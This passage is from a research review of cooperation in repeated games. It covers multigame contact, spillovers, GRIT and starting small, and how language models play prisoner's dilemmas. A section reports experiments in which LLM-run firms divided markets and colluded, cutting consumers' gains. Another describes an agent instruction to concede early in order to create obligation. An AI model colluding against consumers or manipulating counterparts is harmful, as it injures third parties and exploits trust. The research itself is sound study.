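The experiment is an imperfect test of the pooling argument. After round 20, δ was 0.5, below the pooled threshold of 4/7 (about 0.57) for these payoffs. Players who reasoned backwards from that point would have had no reason to cooperate in both games, even with linkage, though people rarely reason that far back. Adding a second game also gives the players more to think about, as well as more dealings with each other.

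### One partner compared with two

Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, avoided the second problem by having all 436 participants play two games and varying only whether they played both with the same partner or each with a different one. In both games, each player earned 135 points for mutual cooperation and 60 for mutual defection, and a player who cooperated with a defector earned 45. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 216 in the "hard" game and 144 in the "easy" one. Players who treat the games separately can sustain cooperation in the easy game if δ is at least 0.11 and in the hard game if δ is at least 0.52. Players who link the games can sustain cooperation in both if δ is at least 0.38.

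Each repeated game lasted at least three rounds and then continued with probability δ, which was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 depending on the group. Participants then moved on to new partners, so those in the δ = 0.5 group had about 25 repeated games in which to learn. In that group, having the same partner in both games should have made cooperation possible in the hard game.

The researchers found no significant difference in cooperation between participants with one partner and those with two, in either game or at any value of δ. But the pattern of cooperation changed. The table shows how often both players cooperated at δ = 0.5. Its last two columns come from a second experiment, in which 128 new participants played the hard game first in each round and learned its result before playing the easy one.

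| Both players cooperated | Same partner | Different partners | Same partner, hard game first | Different partners, hard game first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both games | 24% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
| Only in the hard game | 1% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Only in the easy game | 17% | 26% | 7% | 29% |
| In neither game | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

When participants played both games with the same partner, they more often cooperated in both and less often in just one. In the first experiment, these changes nearly cancelled out. Both players cooperated in the hard game in 25% of rounds with the same partner and 21% with different partners, and in the easy game in 41% and 40%.

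Montez and colleagues looked at participants who had cooperated in both games but whose partner had defected in one. At δ = 0.5, 68% of those with a different partner in each game responded by defecting in one game, 15% defected in both and 17% in neither. Among those with the same partner in both games, 45% defected in one game, 25% in both and 30% in neither. Having the same partner therefore made people more likely to punish in both games, but also more likely not to punish at all.

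Playing the hard game first should have made linkage much more powerful. A player who defects in the hard game gains 81 points but loses 75 of them if the partner retaliates in the easy game of the same round. A player who waits to defect in the easy game gains only 9 points. With this order, the theory predicts that full cooperation is possible from a δ of about 0.06.

Cooperation in the hard game rose from 42% to 59% among participants with one partner, and was now significantly higher than among those with two. But participants with two partners cooperated slightly more in the easy game. Overall cooperation rates, 60% with one partner and 57% with two, did not differ significantly. Payoffs did not differ significantly in either experiment.

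A linked threat does no harm as long as both players cooperate, because nobody has to carry it out. In these experiments there were many defections, and pairs who failed to cooperate in the hard game often stopped cooperating in the easy game too. These pairs could have gone back to treating the games separately, and Montez and colleagues admit they cannot explain why more did not.

### Habits that carry over

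People may also carry behaviour from one game into another when they have no strategic reason to. Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, compared 48 students who played a single game with 164 who played two different games at once, each with a different opponent. There were four games, and each lasted at least 200 rounds. One was a prisoner's dilemma, and another was a "self-interest" game, in which the selfish move is best for both players. In the other two, players earned most by taking turns being selfish, and the reward for this was large in "strong alternation" and small in "weak alternation".

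Playing a second game made people worse at most of these tasks, which the researchers attribute to cognitive load. In strong alternation, the share of rounds in which players successfully took turns fell from 71% to 45%. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 41%, but this difference was not significant, and the control group for that game had only six pairs.

How people played one game also depended on which other game they were playing. In weak alternation, both players cooperated in 31% of rounds if they also played the prisoner's dilemma and in 11% if they also played strong alternation. In the prisoner's dilemma, both defected in 46% of rounds if they also played the self-interest game and in 23% if they also played strong alternation, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.10). Bednar and colleagues found that behaviour in games where people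 acted predictably tended to influence behaviour in games where it varied more.

In *Directional behavioral spillover and cognitive load effects in multiple repeated games*, Liu, Bednar and colleagues (2018) tested the direction in which one game influences how people play another. Each participant played the same game with two partners for 100 rounds, then switched to a new game with one of them while continuing the old game with the other. When people switched between the prisoner's dilemma and an alternation game, they applied strategies from the old game to the new one.

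Participants who played the self-interest game as one of their two games reached the best joint outcome in the other game more often than the control group did. The self-interest game is easy, which may have left them more attention for the harder game. In the 2010 experiment, however, prisoner's dilemma players did worst when their other game was the self-interest game, so the effect of an easy second game remains unclear.

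### Price agreements and goodwill

Cooperation in one game might also create goodwill in another. In *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices*, Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 580 participants at the University of Amsterdam. Participants acted as sellers in market A and then in market B. The seller with the lowest price won the customer, so competition pushed prices towards the minimum, which was 102 in A and 52 in B. Some groups could make binding price agreements in A, but nobody could make agreements in B.

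| | Average price in B without agreements in A | Average price in B with binding agreements in A |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, new rival each period | 53.45 | 55.30 |
| Three sellers, new rivals each period | 52.28 | 52.32 |
| Two sellers, same rival throughout | 60.18 | 60.45 |

Only the difference in the first row is significant. Those sellers faced a new rival in the next period, so fear of later retaliation probably doesn't explain it. Hinloopen and colleagues think sellers were returning a favour. After the market game, the researchers measured how much participants cared about other people's earnings. Agreements in A did not raise the prices that the most selfish quarter of participants asked in B.

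When the agreements in A were not binding, sellers mostly broke them, and the average price in B was 53.16. When agreements were binding but sellers faced different rivals in the two markets, the price was 54.12. This was neither significantly above the 53.45 that sellers charged without agreements nor significantly below 55.30, so the experiment leaves some doubt about whether the effect requires the same rival in both markets.

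The third row is the most relevant to agents who meet repeatedly. Pairs who stayed together charged about 60 in market B even without an agreement in A, and the agreements had no measurable effect.

### Which limits an AI agent would share

Poor memory may be one reason people fall short of the models. Rossetti and colleagues simulated this by having players sometimes swap what happened in the two games. A swap makes no difference if the other side made the same move in both games. When each game was with a different partner, the swaps acted like crosstalk and cooperation fell slightly.

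When players had the same partner in both games, mixing up their memories of the two games increased cooperation. It gave them another reason to link the games and cooperate fully only after cooperation in both. A player who responds the same way to a defection in either game will still respond as intended after confusing the two. This confusion therefore can't explain why students with a single partner did worse than the control group.

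Two other changes to the model could push cooperation between the same partners below its level in a single game. One was a tendency to make the same move in both games. The other was narrow bracketing, in which players revise their strategy for one game without considering the effect on the other.

An AI agent with a full record of both games could look up who did what, so it should be less prone to swapped memories if it reads the record correctly. A full record would not prevent narrow bracketing. A company might even cause it by assigning a separate agent to each of its contracts with a supplier, because each agent would try to improve the results of its own contract. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models tend to repeat the same move across games.

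Players also can't tell from a record why a partner defected. Suppose player A plays tit-for-tat separately in each of two games, while player B cooperates in both only if A cooperated in both in the previous round. A then defects by mistake in game 1.

| Round | A's moves (game 1, game 2) | B's moves (game 1, game 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | C, C |
| 2 | C, C | D, D |
| 3 | D, D | C, C |
| 4 | C, C | D, D |

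B punishes the mistake in both games. Both players remember everything perfectly, but A doesn't know B's rule, so the defection in game 2 looks unprovoked to A. A copies it, and the two then take turns defecting in both games until another mistake occurs. If B had also kept the games separate, the defections would have stayed in game 1.

B could avoid the problem by explaining its rule, if the two could communicate. In the two prisoner's dilemma experiments with shared partners, people could signal only through their moves. Those moves gave a mixed signal, since at δ = 0.5 only a quarter of the participants in the first experiment of Montez and colleagues answered a defection in one game by defecting in both. Someone tempted to defect in the hard game therefore had little reason to expect that doing so would end their partner's cooperation in the easy one. An AI agent that could not send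 messages would face the same difficulty.

### Language models that meet in two markets

A preprint search found no experiment in which language models played simultaneous prisoner's dilemmas, or in which researchers varied the number of markets that pricing algorithms shared.

The closest test is in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of the same model ran competing firms that could both sell the same two goods. In each round, the firms decided how much of each good to produce, and a good's price fell as its total output rose. The models saw the previous 15 rounds and their own notes, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. They did not know that the game would end after 50 rounds.

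In a run with GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues present as representative, each firm ended up as the only seller of one good, and no firm returned to a market after leaving it. Consumers' gains from trade were about 73% of what they would have been under competition.

In that run, each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. By the paper's price formula, a firm earns about 1,444 per round if both firms compete in both markets, and 1,800 if it is the sole seller of the good it makes for 40. A firm that returned to its rival's market would earn another 200 in the first round, but the rival could respond by entering the firm's own market. A firm that leaves a market gives up all its profit there, so leaving is profitable only if the rival gives up something in the other market.

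This looks like linkage, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations. The same two firms always met in both markets, and there was no comparison group of firms that faced a different rival in each. The models may have specialised in the good they could produce more cheaply, although GPT-4.1 also divided the markets when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50. No firm returned to a market it had left, so it is unknown whether its rival would have retaliated.

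In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested six pairings of models in the same kind of market, and three of the pairings combined different models. They classed half of the 90 runs without rules against collusion as severely collusive. The mixed pairs make it less likely that market division depends on a model facing a copy of itself, but these firms, too, met the same rival in both markets.

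## Small unilateral concessions and gradual trust

In the market experiment with GPT-4.1, a firm that left one market gave up its profit there without knowing whether its rival would leave the other. Tit-for-tat players face a similar problem once their cooperation has broken down. Each defects because the other has just defected, so they stay in mutual defection until one cooperates despite the other's last defection.

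A unilateral concession is a cooperative step taken without any promise of a return. Generous tit-for-tat players make such concessions at random. A player can also concede deliberately, choosing when to do it and how much to risk, and can tell the partner about the concession. Most of the research on deliberate concessions comes from psychologists and economists who study people.

### The price of trying

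If two players defect in every round at the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with δ = 0.9, each expects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. Player A could instead cooperate for two rounds to see whether B responds.

If B plays tit-for-tat, A gets 0 in the first round. B copies A's cooperation in the second round, and both cooperate from then on, so A expects 3δ/(1 − δ) = 27 points. If B always defects, A gets 0 twice and then returns to defection, which gives it 10δ² = 8.1 points. A therefore gains 17 points or loses 1.9. If p is the chance that B responds, trying is worthwhile when

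17p > 1.9(1 − p),

or when p is above about 10%.

Cooperating for only one round would be a less risky test, since A would lose just 1 point if B did not respond. But A would then defect in the same round that a tit-for-tat partner cooperated in return, and the partner would defect again in the next round.

A smaller concession risks much less. Suppose A cooperates in one-tenth of its dealings with B and keeps defecting in the rest, and that both cooperate in everything from the third round if B responds. A loses 0.19 points if B doesn't respond and still gains 16.28 if B does, because nearly all of the gain comes from the later rounds. The concession is therefore worth making if the chance of a response exceeds 0.19/16.47, or about 1.2%. If A cooperates in only one-hundredth of its dealings, the threshold falls to 0.12%.

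Even when a concession is worthwhile, each player would rather the other made it. In the full-stakes example, a successful conceder expects 27 points and its partner 32, because the partner gets 5 points in the first round. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) describes the nuclear arms race as a waiting game in which each side does nothing and tries to force the other to concede. Small concessions shorten the wait by reducing the advantage of going second. At a tenth of the stakes, that advantage falls from 5 points to half a point.

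### Why cheap concessions are weak evidence

A player that plans to exploit its partner later also gives up little by making a small concession. For example, a player that knows it will leave after the third round might plan to cooperate in the first two and defect in the third.

At full stakes, this player gets 0 + 3 + 5 = 8 points if the partner responds and 1 point if it doesn't, compared with 3 from constant defection. It gains 5 points or loses 2, so the plan beats constant defection on average only if the chance of a response is above 2/7, or about 29%. Defecting in the second round would lower this threshold to 25%. If the first two rounds are played at a tenth of the stakes, the original plan gains 4.1 points or loses 0.2, and its threshold falls to 4.7%.

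| Chance of a response above which conceding pays | Full stakes | A tenth of the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Player who wants lasting cooperation | 10% | 1.2% |
| Player who plans to exploit the partner in round three | 29% | 4.7% |

If partners respond 20% of the time, only the first player has a reason to make a full-stakes concession, but both players have a reason to make a small one. The partner can learn a lot about the other player's intentions from a large concession but very little from a small one.

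Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) raise the same objection in *Building rational cooperation*. Starting with low stakes makes it less risky to build cooperation, but it also makes it more attractive to cooperate at first and exploit the partner once the stakes rise. A wary partner will therefore suspect anyone who starts by cooperating. Whether small concessions help on balance depends on how many exploiters there are and how quickly the stakes rise.

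### Osgood's rules

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed the best-known plan for making concessions to an opponent who may not be trustworthy in a 1962 book about the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under the plan, called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), one side announces and carries out small concessions, then makes larger ones if the other side responds. The table compares the ten rules given by Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, with the behaviour of a tit-for-tat player.

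| Rule for a player using GRIT | Tit-for-tat player |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against a nuclear attack. | Can always retaliate, since no move takes away the option to defect. |
| 2. Keep enough conventional forces to answer an attack at its own level. | Answers each defection with one defection. |
| 3. Take bigger risks if the opponent reciprocates, and otherwise continue with steps of about the same size. | Returns what it received and never adds to it. |
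| 4. Vary the kind of concession and the place. | Responds in the game where the partner moved. |
| 5. Show a sincere intent to reduce tension. | Shows its intent only through its moves. |
| 6. Announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy. | Announces nothing. |
| 7. Invite the opponent to reciprocate in some form. | Issues no invitation, and responds only to the partner's move in the game. |
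| 8. Carry out announced steps on schedule, even if the opponent has promised nothing. | Waits for the partner's last move before choosing its own. |
| 9. Continue for a considerable time, even without a response. | Stops cooperating after a single defection. |
| 10. Make each step unambiguous and easy to verify. | Relies on the partner to see its moves correctly. |

Rule 9 gets a pair out of mutual defection. Osgood compares the pressure of repeated concessions to "the steady pounding on a nail", and admits that most military men dislike the idea. The player loses little if the steps are small. In the example above, a player who concedes a tenth of the stakes in every round to a partner who never responds loses 0.1 points a round, or 1 point over the whole game. That is less than the 1.9 points for two rounds of full cooperation.

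Rule 3, not rule 9, gives a selfish partner a reason to reciprocate. A partner that accepts every small concession and gives nothing back gets 1.4 points a round for as long as the concessions last. If it reciprocates, it can bring about larger concessions and eventually get 3 points a round.

Rules 5 to 7 rest on psychology, and here Osgood disagrees most with the idea behind tit-for-tat. He thinks that people's reactions to threats and promises are incompatible, so a player who mixes the two, as tit-for-tat does, makes both less credible. He also warns against specifying exactly what the opponent should do in return, because that turns an invitation into a demand and implies retaliation if the opponent refuses. In his view, reciprocating voluntarily does the most to make an opponent conciliatory.

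The fourth rule suits partners who share several channels. A player can concede in one channel and then in another, so that it doesn't weaken its position too far in any of them. The partner also has more ways to respond, since Osgood does not require the response to be the same kind of concession.

The six rules that the Clinton St. Quarterly quotes from the 1962 book include no counterpart to the first two in the table. One of the six, which Osgood later dropped, was to keep the opponent from predicting the area, place and time of a concession before its announcement. The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that Osgood's later criteria put much more weight on protecting the conceding side if the opponent defects. She also cites Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that an opponent who proved trustworthy on small matters will remain so on larger ones, where it has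 more to gain by cheating. The added protection does not remove this objection.

Osgood's main real-world example began on 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another country resumed. Five days later, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Both sides then took further steps, including setting up a hotline between the two capitals and signing a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. Osgood counts this as a success because each side answered most of the other's steps with roughly equal ones.

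It is doubtful whether Kennedy was following GRIT. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had not heard of it at the time and said that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The Cuban Missile Crisis of the previous autumn may also have made both governments more willing to compromise, regardless of any concessions. By autumn the exchange had stalled. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni blamed objections from allies, the approaching election year, and fear in Washington that expectations were too high. The Soviets had begun making their own offers, which the Americans would have had to match.

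### Laboratory tests of GRIT

Psychologists could test the strategy more cleanly by having people play the prisoner's dilemma against a programmed partner. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 individuals and 32 groups each played 30 rounds against a program they believed was a person. The GRIT program began with a general statement of intent, announced its choices, and sometimes retaliated when participants exploited it. A second program made deceptive announcements, a third played tit-for-tat without messages, and a fourth cooperated half the time.

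GRIT produced more cooperation than the other three programs, from both individuals and groups. In the last ten rounds, all four programs cooperated constantly and without announcements, and by the end the difference had disappeared. GRIT's advantage was therefore in getting cooperation started, since constant cooperation eventually worked as well.

Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, classified 87 participants as cooperators or competitors. A programmed partner then cooperated half the time for ten rounds and used GRIT, tit-for-tat or constant cooperation for the next ten. Both kinds of participant responded cooperatively only to GRIT. The competitors' response is surprising because they might have been expected to exploit any concession, and they rated people in general as more competitive and untruthful than the cooperators did.

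This experiment is more informative than the earlier one because it included a group that faced constant cooperation. Over ten rounds, that group responded less well than the participants who faced GRIT, so generous moves alone were not enough. Something else in the strategy must have mattered, such as the announcements or the retaliation, but neither experiment separates the two. In the 1978 study, the tit-for-tat program sent no messages, so GRIT may have done better because it included them.

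Both experiments also leave out deadlock, the situation for which Osgood designed GRIT. The 1983 participants encountered GRIT after ten rounds with a partner who cooperated half the time, which may be confusing but is not a deadlock. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed a wider range of evidence, including studies of relations between nations. He concluded that the best policy is generally to reciprocate, and to use unilateral concessions to break out of mutual competition. On this view, a player could use tit-for-tat and switch to GRIT only when the two sides are stuck in mutual competition.

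### Starting small in theory

New partners can similarly limit their risk by starting with a small project and expanding it if all goes well. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), two partners jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. Neither knows whether the other is trustworthy. In the most efficient equilibria of this model, analyzed in Watson's later paper *Starting Small and Commitment*, the partners generally start small and the stakes grow over time.

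Watson finds that two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at the outset. This may be because they can start with small stakes. With δ = 0.9, a player who thought that only one partner in five hundred would respond could still try cooperating at a hundredth of the full stakes without expecting a net loss.

The stakes must not grow too quickly, though, or untrustworthy partners will wait. Suppose that a betrayal ends the relationship and leaves both sides with nothing afterwards. An impatient partner, with a δ of only 0.3, faces a cooperator at stakes s. Betrayal now earns it 5s. If it cooperates now and betrays in the next round, when the stakes have risen to s′, it expects

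3s + 0.3 × 5s′.

An impatient partner does at least as well by betraying now as by waiting if the next round's stakes are no more than 4/3 of the current stakes. So if the stakes rise by less than a third each round, impatient partners reveal themselves by betraying while they can do little damage. With increases of a third, it takes about eight to get from a tenth of full stakes to full stakes.

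Keeping to such a schedule can be difficult because, after a few rounds without a betrayal, the partners trust each other more and would both like to skip the remaining steps. An impatient partner who expects this has a reason to delay betrayal until the stakes jump. Watson's 1999 paper therefore applies a strong test of whether an equilibrium survives renegotiation, and finds that only one does. The surviving equilibrium also starts small, but untrustworthy partners reveal themselves more slowly than in the most efficient equilibria.

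Unlike Watson's partners, players who use "raise-the-stakes", a strategy from biology, don't need to agree on the stakes. Roberts and Sherratt (1998) proposed the strategy in *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment*. Players invest a minimal amount at first, then slightly more each time if their partner has matched or exceeded their last investment. In a simulated population that included several kinds of cheater, cooperation emerged through this strategy.

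A gradual start reduces earnings even if both partners are trustworthy. Suppose two players begin at 10% of full investment, add 10 percentage points each round until they reach 100%, and earn in proportion to what they invest. With δ = 0.9, they expect to earn only 65% of what they would have earned by cooperating fully from the start.

The strategy can also be fragile if a player who receives less than it gave cuts its next investment to its partner's level. When one of two fully invested players gives nothing by mistake, the other gives nothing in the next round. In that same round, the first player raises its investment to a tenth because it received more than it gave. It has now given more than its partner, so it cuts back to nothing while the partner goes up to a tenth. The two keep alternating like tit-for-tat players after a mistake, but with almost no cooperation left.

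### Starting small with people

People tend to build up their investments. In an experiment reported in *The development of cooperative relationships*, participants chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled each donation. Participants gave more over successive rounds, both to a partner who could choose freely and to a confederate of the experimenters who always returned the same amount. They also tended to match changes in what their partner gave, so they combined escalation with something like tit-for-tat. We cannot tell from this whether starting small led them to cooperate more than a bolder start would have.

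Andreoni and Samuelson tested that by having people play the prisoner's dilemma exactly twice. They fixed the total stakes but varied the share that came in the second game. Purely selfish players would defect in both games whatever the shares. Andreoni and Samuelson assume instead that each player prefers to cooperate if the chance that the partner will cooperate is above a personal threshold. A player with a threshold below zero always wants to cooperate, and one with a threshold above one never does.

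Their assumptions allow, for example, thresholds spread evenly from −1/2 to 3/2. A quarter of players then always cooperate, a quarter always defect, and half cooperate conditionally. In a single game, exactly half of all players cooperate, because a player whose threshold is 1/2 is indifferent when half of the others cooperate. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten would not change this. So in their model, starting small can work only by connecting the two games.

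The more is at stake in the second game, the more a player gains by cooperating in the first, since this makes the partner more optimistic and thus more cooperative later. But more players then cooperate early only to encourage their partner, so mutual cooperation in the first game is more likely to be followed by a defection in the second. Shifting stakes to the second game also leaves less money in the first, where players cooperate more. Andreoni and Samuelson calculate that total earnings are highest when the stakes in the second game are one and a half to two times those in the first.

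An experiment with two successive games confirmed that it is best to put most of the stakes in the second game, leaving between a third and two-fifths of the total for the first. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, point out that participants in that experiment cooperated little when the stakes were high.

Ye and colleagues found a larger effect in a different kind of game. In each of 12 periods, every member of a group contributed either a set stake or nothing. Members earned a return only if everyone contributed; otherwise, contributors lost their stake. All groups faced the same stakes in the last six periods, but the stakes followed one of three paths in the first six.

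| Stakes in the first six periods | Groups in which everyone contributed in the final period |
|---|---|
| High throughout | 16.7% |
| Low, then a jump to high stakes in period 7 | 33.3% |
| Rising a little each period | 61.1% |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that the pace of increase matters as well as a low start. The earlier calculation assumed a jump from a tenth of the stakes to full stakes in the third round. These groups did much better when the stakes rose in more steps.

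Ye and colleagues attribute the result to learning. Each success makes members more confident that the others will contribute, and a small increase barely reduces that confidence. A further experiment that asked participants what they expected of the others supported this explanation. Participants' confidence also carried over when the researchers mixed everyone into new groups. Those who had experienced gradual increases were 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute at first, but they contributed less once they found that their new partners were not contributing.

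In this game, a member earns most by contributing when all the others contribute, so an exploiter would gain nothing by building up false trust. This is probably a large part of why raising the stakes gradually worked so much better here than in Andreoni and Samuelson's prisoner's dilemma. The result applies best to partners who want the same outcome and only doubt each other's commitment.

### Concessions between language models

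Researchers have begun to give such strategies to language-model agents as written instructions. *ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve of them in Sotopia, a benchmark in which two models play characters with private goals and talk for up to 20 turns. At every turn, a small program selects an instruction for each agent and adds it to the description of the agent's character, without changing the language model itself. A neural network predicts how well each instruction would work at that point in the conversation, and the program selects partly at random, giving more weight to instructions with high recent predictions.

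Three of the instructions concern reciprocity. Under the GRIT instruction, an agent facing a deadlock should announce and make a small concession, invite a response without demanding one, and concede more if the other side responds. Under another, the agent should offer a small concession early in the conversation. Under the tit-for-tat instruction, it should make a concession only if it gets an equal one in return.

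The early-concession instruction differs from GRIT in its purpose, which is to create a sense of obligation, on the grounds that this often brings larger returns. An agent following it might behave much like one using GRIT for the first few turns, but it would have the motive that Andreoni and Samuelson expect a wary partner to suspect.

On the 14 hardest scenarios, the average score rose from 3.02 without instructions to 3.53 with ALSO. Ratings of the relationship between the characters, on a scale from −5 to 5, rose from 1.32 to 2.43. Another selection method using the same pool of instructions reached an overall score of 3.43, so most of the improvement did not depend on how ALSO chose instructions. Another language model judged the conversations and gave all these scores.

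In one example from Li and colleagues, a homeowner wants her cousin's partner to move out, and the guest wants to stay. Without instructions, the two repeated their positions until time ran out. With ALSO, the homeowner suggested a short extension, and the guest agreed to start looking for another place and asked for a couple more weeks. Li and colleagues attribute the guest's concession to the GRIT instruction, but the prompt printed beside the concession is a different instruction from the pool, about trading on different priorities.

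Li and colleagues did not measure the effect of concessions separately. They removed parts of the selection program and varied the number and diversity of the instructions, but did not test the pool without GRIT or the early concession. They did report that conversations had a higher average final score with each of the twelve instructions than with no instruction (3.79). The average was highest, at 4.00, for appeals to logic and for treating disagreement as productive.

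GRIT's average therefore lies in that narrow range, but even an exact figure would be hard to interpret. The program chose instructions to suit the conversation, and an agent could receive several different ones in a single conversation. If the program tended to choose GRIT when talks had stalled, the average would make GRIT look worse than it is. A fair test would start from the same stalled conversations and instruct only some of the agents to concede.

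## Which strategies language models use

An instruction such as GRIT tells a language model how to treat its partner. Without one, researchers have to infer the model's strategy, but its moves rarely reveal it when both players cooperate. Pal and colleagues therefore asked each model 50 times for its opening move and for its move after every possible outcome of the previous round.

### Five models and their strategies

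The table gives the percentage of cooperative answers at the standard payoffs and the closest strategy from the literature.

| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After being the exploiter | After both defected | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 | Win-stay, lose-shift, roughly |
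| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 | Generous tit-for-tat, roughly |

All five models kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, and only Llama ever cooperated after being exploited. The models differed most after exploiting a partner. Claude and Llama went back to cooperating, while Gemini and GPT-4o kept defecting.

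The intermediate percentages are uncertain. With 50 answers, Gemini's 42% is compatible with a true rate from 29% to 56%. The researchers also chose settings that make a model's answers as repeatable as possible, so these percentages reflect variation they had tried to suppress.

When the prompt described a single round with no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, and Gemini cooperated 16% of the time. The prospect of more rounds clearly affects whether these four models cooperate. Llama cooperated all 50 times in the single round too.

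All five strategies are partner strategies in a game that never ends. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still equilibria. Claude's strategy, Forgiver, is no longer one because a player who always defects against it alternates between 5 points and 1 point, starting with the 5. The defector's advantage is negligible in such a long game, but if the chance of ending is 50% (δ = 0.5), the defector can expect 1.33 points more than the 6 a cooperator would get.

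### Changing the length of the game

As the expected future gets shorter, a player should become less forgiving and eventually unwilling to cooperate at all. Pal and colleagues tested this by adding a line that gave the chance of the game ending after each round, using values that correspond to a δ of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

Claude played Forgiver at all four values of δ. At δ = 0.5, nearly all of a million randomly drawn memory-one strategies earned more against Claude's strategy than it would have earned against itself. Whenever the prompt mentioned a chance of the game ending, even 1%, Llama stopped being generous and played a strategy very close to grim trigger.

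GPT-5 did adapt to δ. When δ fell from 0.99 to 0.5, its cooperation rate dropped from 86% to 18% after it exploited a partner and from 100% to 64% after mutual defection. Gemini opened with cooperation 98% of the time at δ = 0.99 and less than half the time at δ = 0.5, although the paper's tables disagree on the second figure (20% in one, 46% in another). GPT-4o's cooperation rate after mutual defection rose and fell with no clear pattern.

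GPT-5 and Gemini thus responded most sensibly to δ, but neither had an equilibrium strategy at any of the four values. Llama had one at all four, although its strategy barely changed with δ. Grim trigger is an equilibrium at any δ of 0.5 or more, so a model can pass this test without taking future payoffs into account.

The models also played each other over ten rounds, one game for each pairing. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games, while the others cooperated throughout. No model defected before the last round, although backward induction would require it.

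Claude and GPT-4o had never cooperated in the single-round prompt, and a round they know is the last offers the same choice. Either they treated the two situations differently, or nine rounds of cooperation influenced their tenth move.

### Raising the cost of cooperation

Pal and colleagues used what is effectively a donation game, with a benefit b of 10 and a cost c that they varied between 0 and 10. Each player also received c extra points per round, which does not change the incentives.

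Forgiver is an equilibrium of the long game only if the cost c is less than half of b. Claude used forgiver at every cost up to 9. At c = 9, a constant defector would average 14 points a round against forgiver, while mutual cooperation earns each player 10. At c = 10, Claude switched to tit-for-tat.

GPT-4o changed from win-stay, lose-shift to something close to grim trigger once the cost, c, reached 2. GPT-5 became less forgiving as the cost rose, cooperating after mutual defection 98% of the time at c = 1 and 48% at c = 9. Gemini cooperated in the first round 92% of the time at c = 1 and 10% at c = 9.

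Llama's answers are hard to explain. After being exploited, it cooperated 26% of the time at c = 2, 60% at c = 3, 10% at c = 5 and 94% at c = 10, where a player who cooperates loses as much as the other gains, so the pair gains nothing overall.

### Adding one sentence

Adding one sentence to the prompt changed the strategies more than varying any of these payoffs or probabilities did. Pal and colleagues tried nine sentences, five of which appear below with the closest strategy for each model.

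| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always-defect | Always-defect | Always-defect | Near always-defect | Near grim trigger |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always-defect | Near always-defect | Near always-defect | Near win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about winning." | Always-defect | Near always-defect | Always-defect | Near grim trigger | Grim trigger |
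| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Near always-cooperate | Near Forgiver | Near Forgiver | Near Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always-cooperate | Always-cooperate | Always-cooperate | Always-cooperate | Near Forgiver |

The instruction to maximise points is the most revealing, because the original prompt already defined the final reward as the total number of points. Yet with this instruction added, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o went from full or nearly full cooperation with their own copies to defecting from the first round. Two players who both defect earn 1 point each per round, when they could have earned 3 by cooperating, so the models did worse at the goal they were given.

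The sentence may have acted as a hint about how selfish to be. Whatever the reason, its effect makes studies hard to compare, because other prompts, including CoopEval's, tell agents to maximise their own points. A low cooperation rate in such a study might be partly due to that instruction.

### The tournaments

Pal and colleagues entered the five strategies in a round-robin tournament for each of 15 versions of the prompt: the original, "Play like a pro", the four values of δ, and the nine costs from 1 to 9. They report in their main text that Claude won 12 of the 15 tournaments and always finished in the top three, and they conclude that Forgiver is robustly successful among language models.

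The tables in the paper's supplement do not support this. In them, Claude finished first in seven tournaments, including two ties, and last in two (δ = 0.5 and c = 9). GPT-4o won when the cost c was 4, 6 or 7, and Gemini won when it was 8 or 9.

Many of the margins are also tiny. With the original prompt, GPT-5 beat Claude by 14.9793 points to 14.9792. The four models other than Gemini always cooperated with one another, so their ranking depended on how they handled Gemini's opening defections. At c = 9, where Gemini opened with a defection 90% of the time, it averaged 13.6 points a round against Claude, and Claude averaged 5.0.

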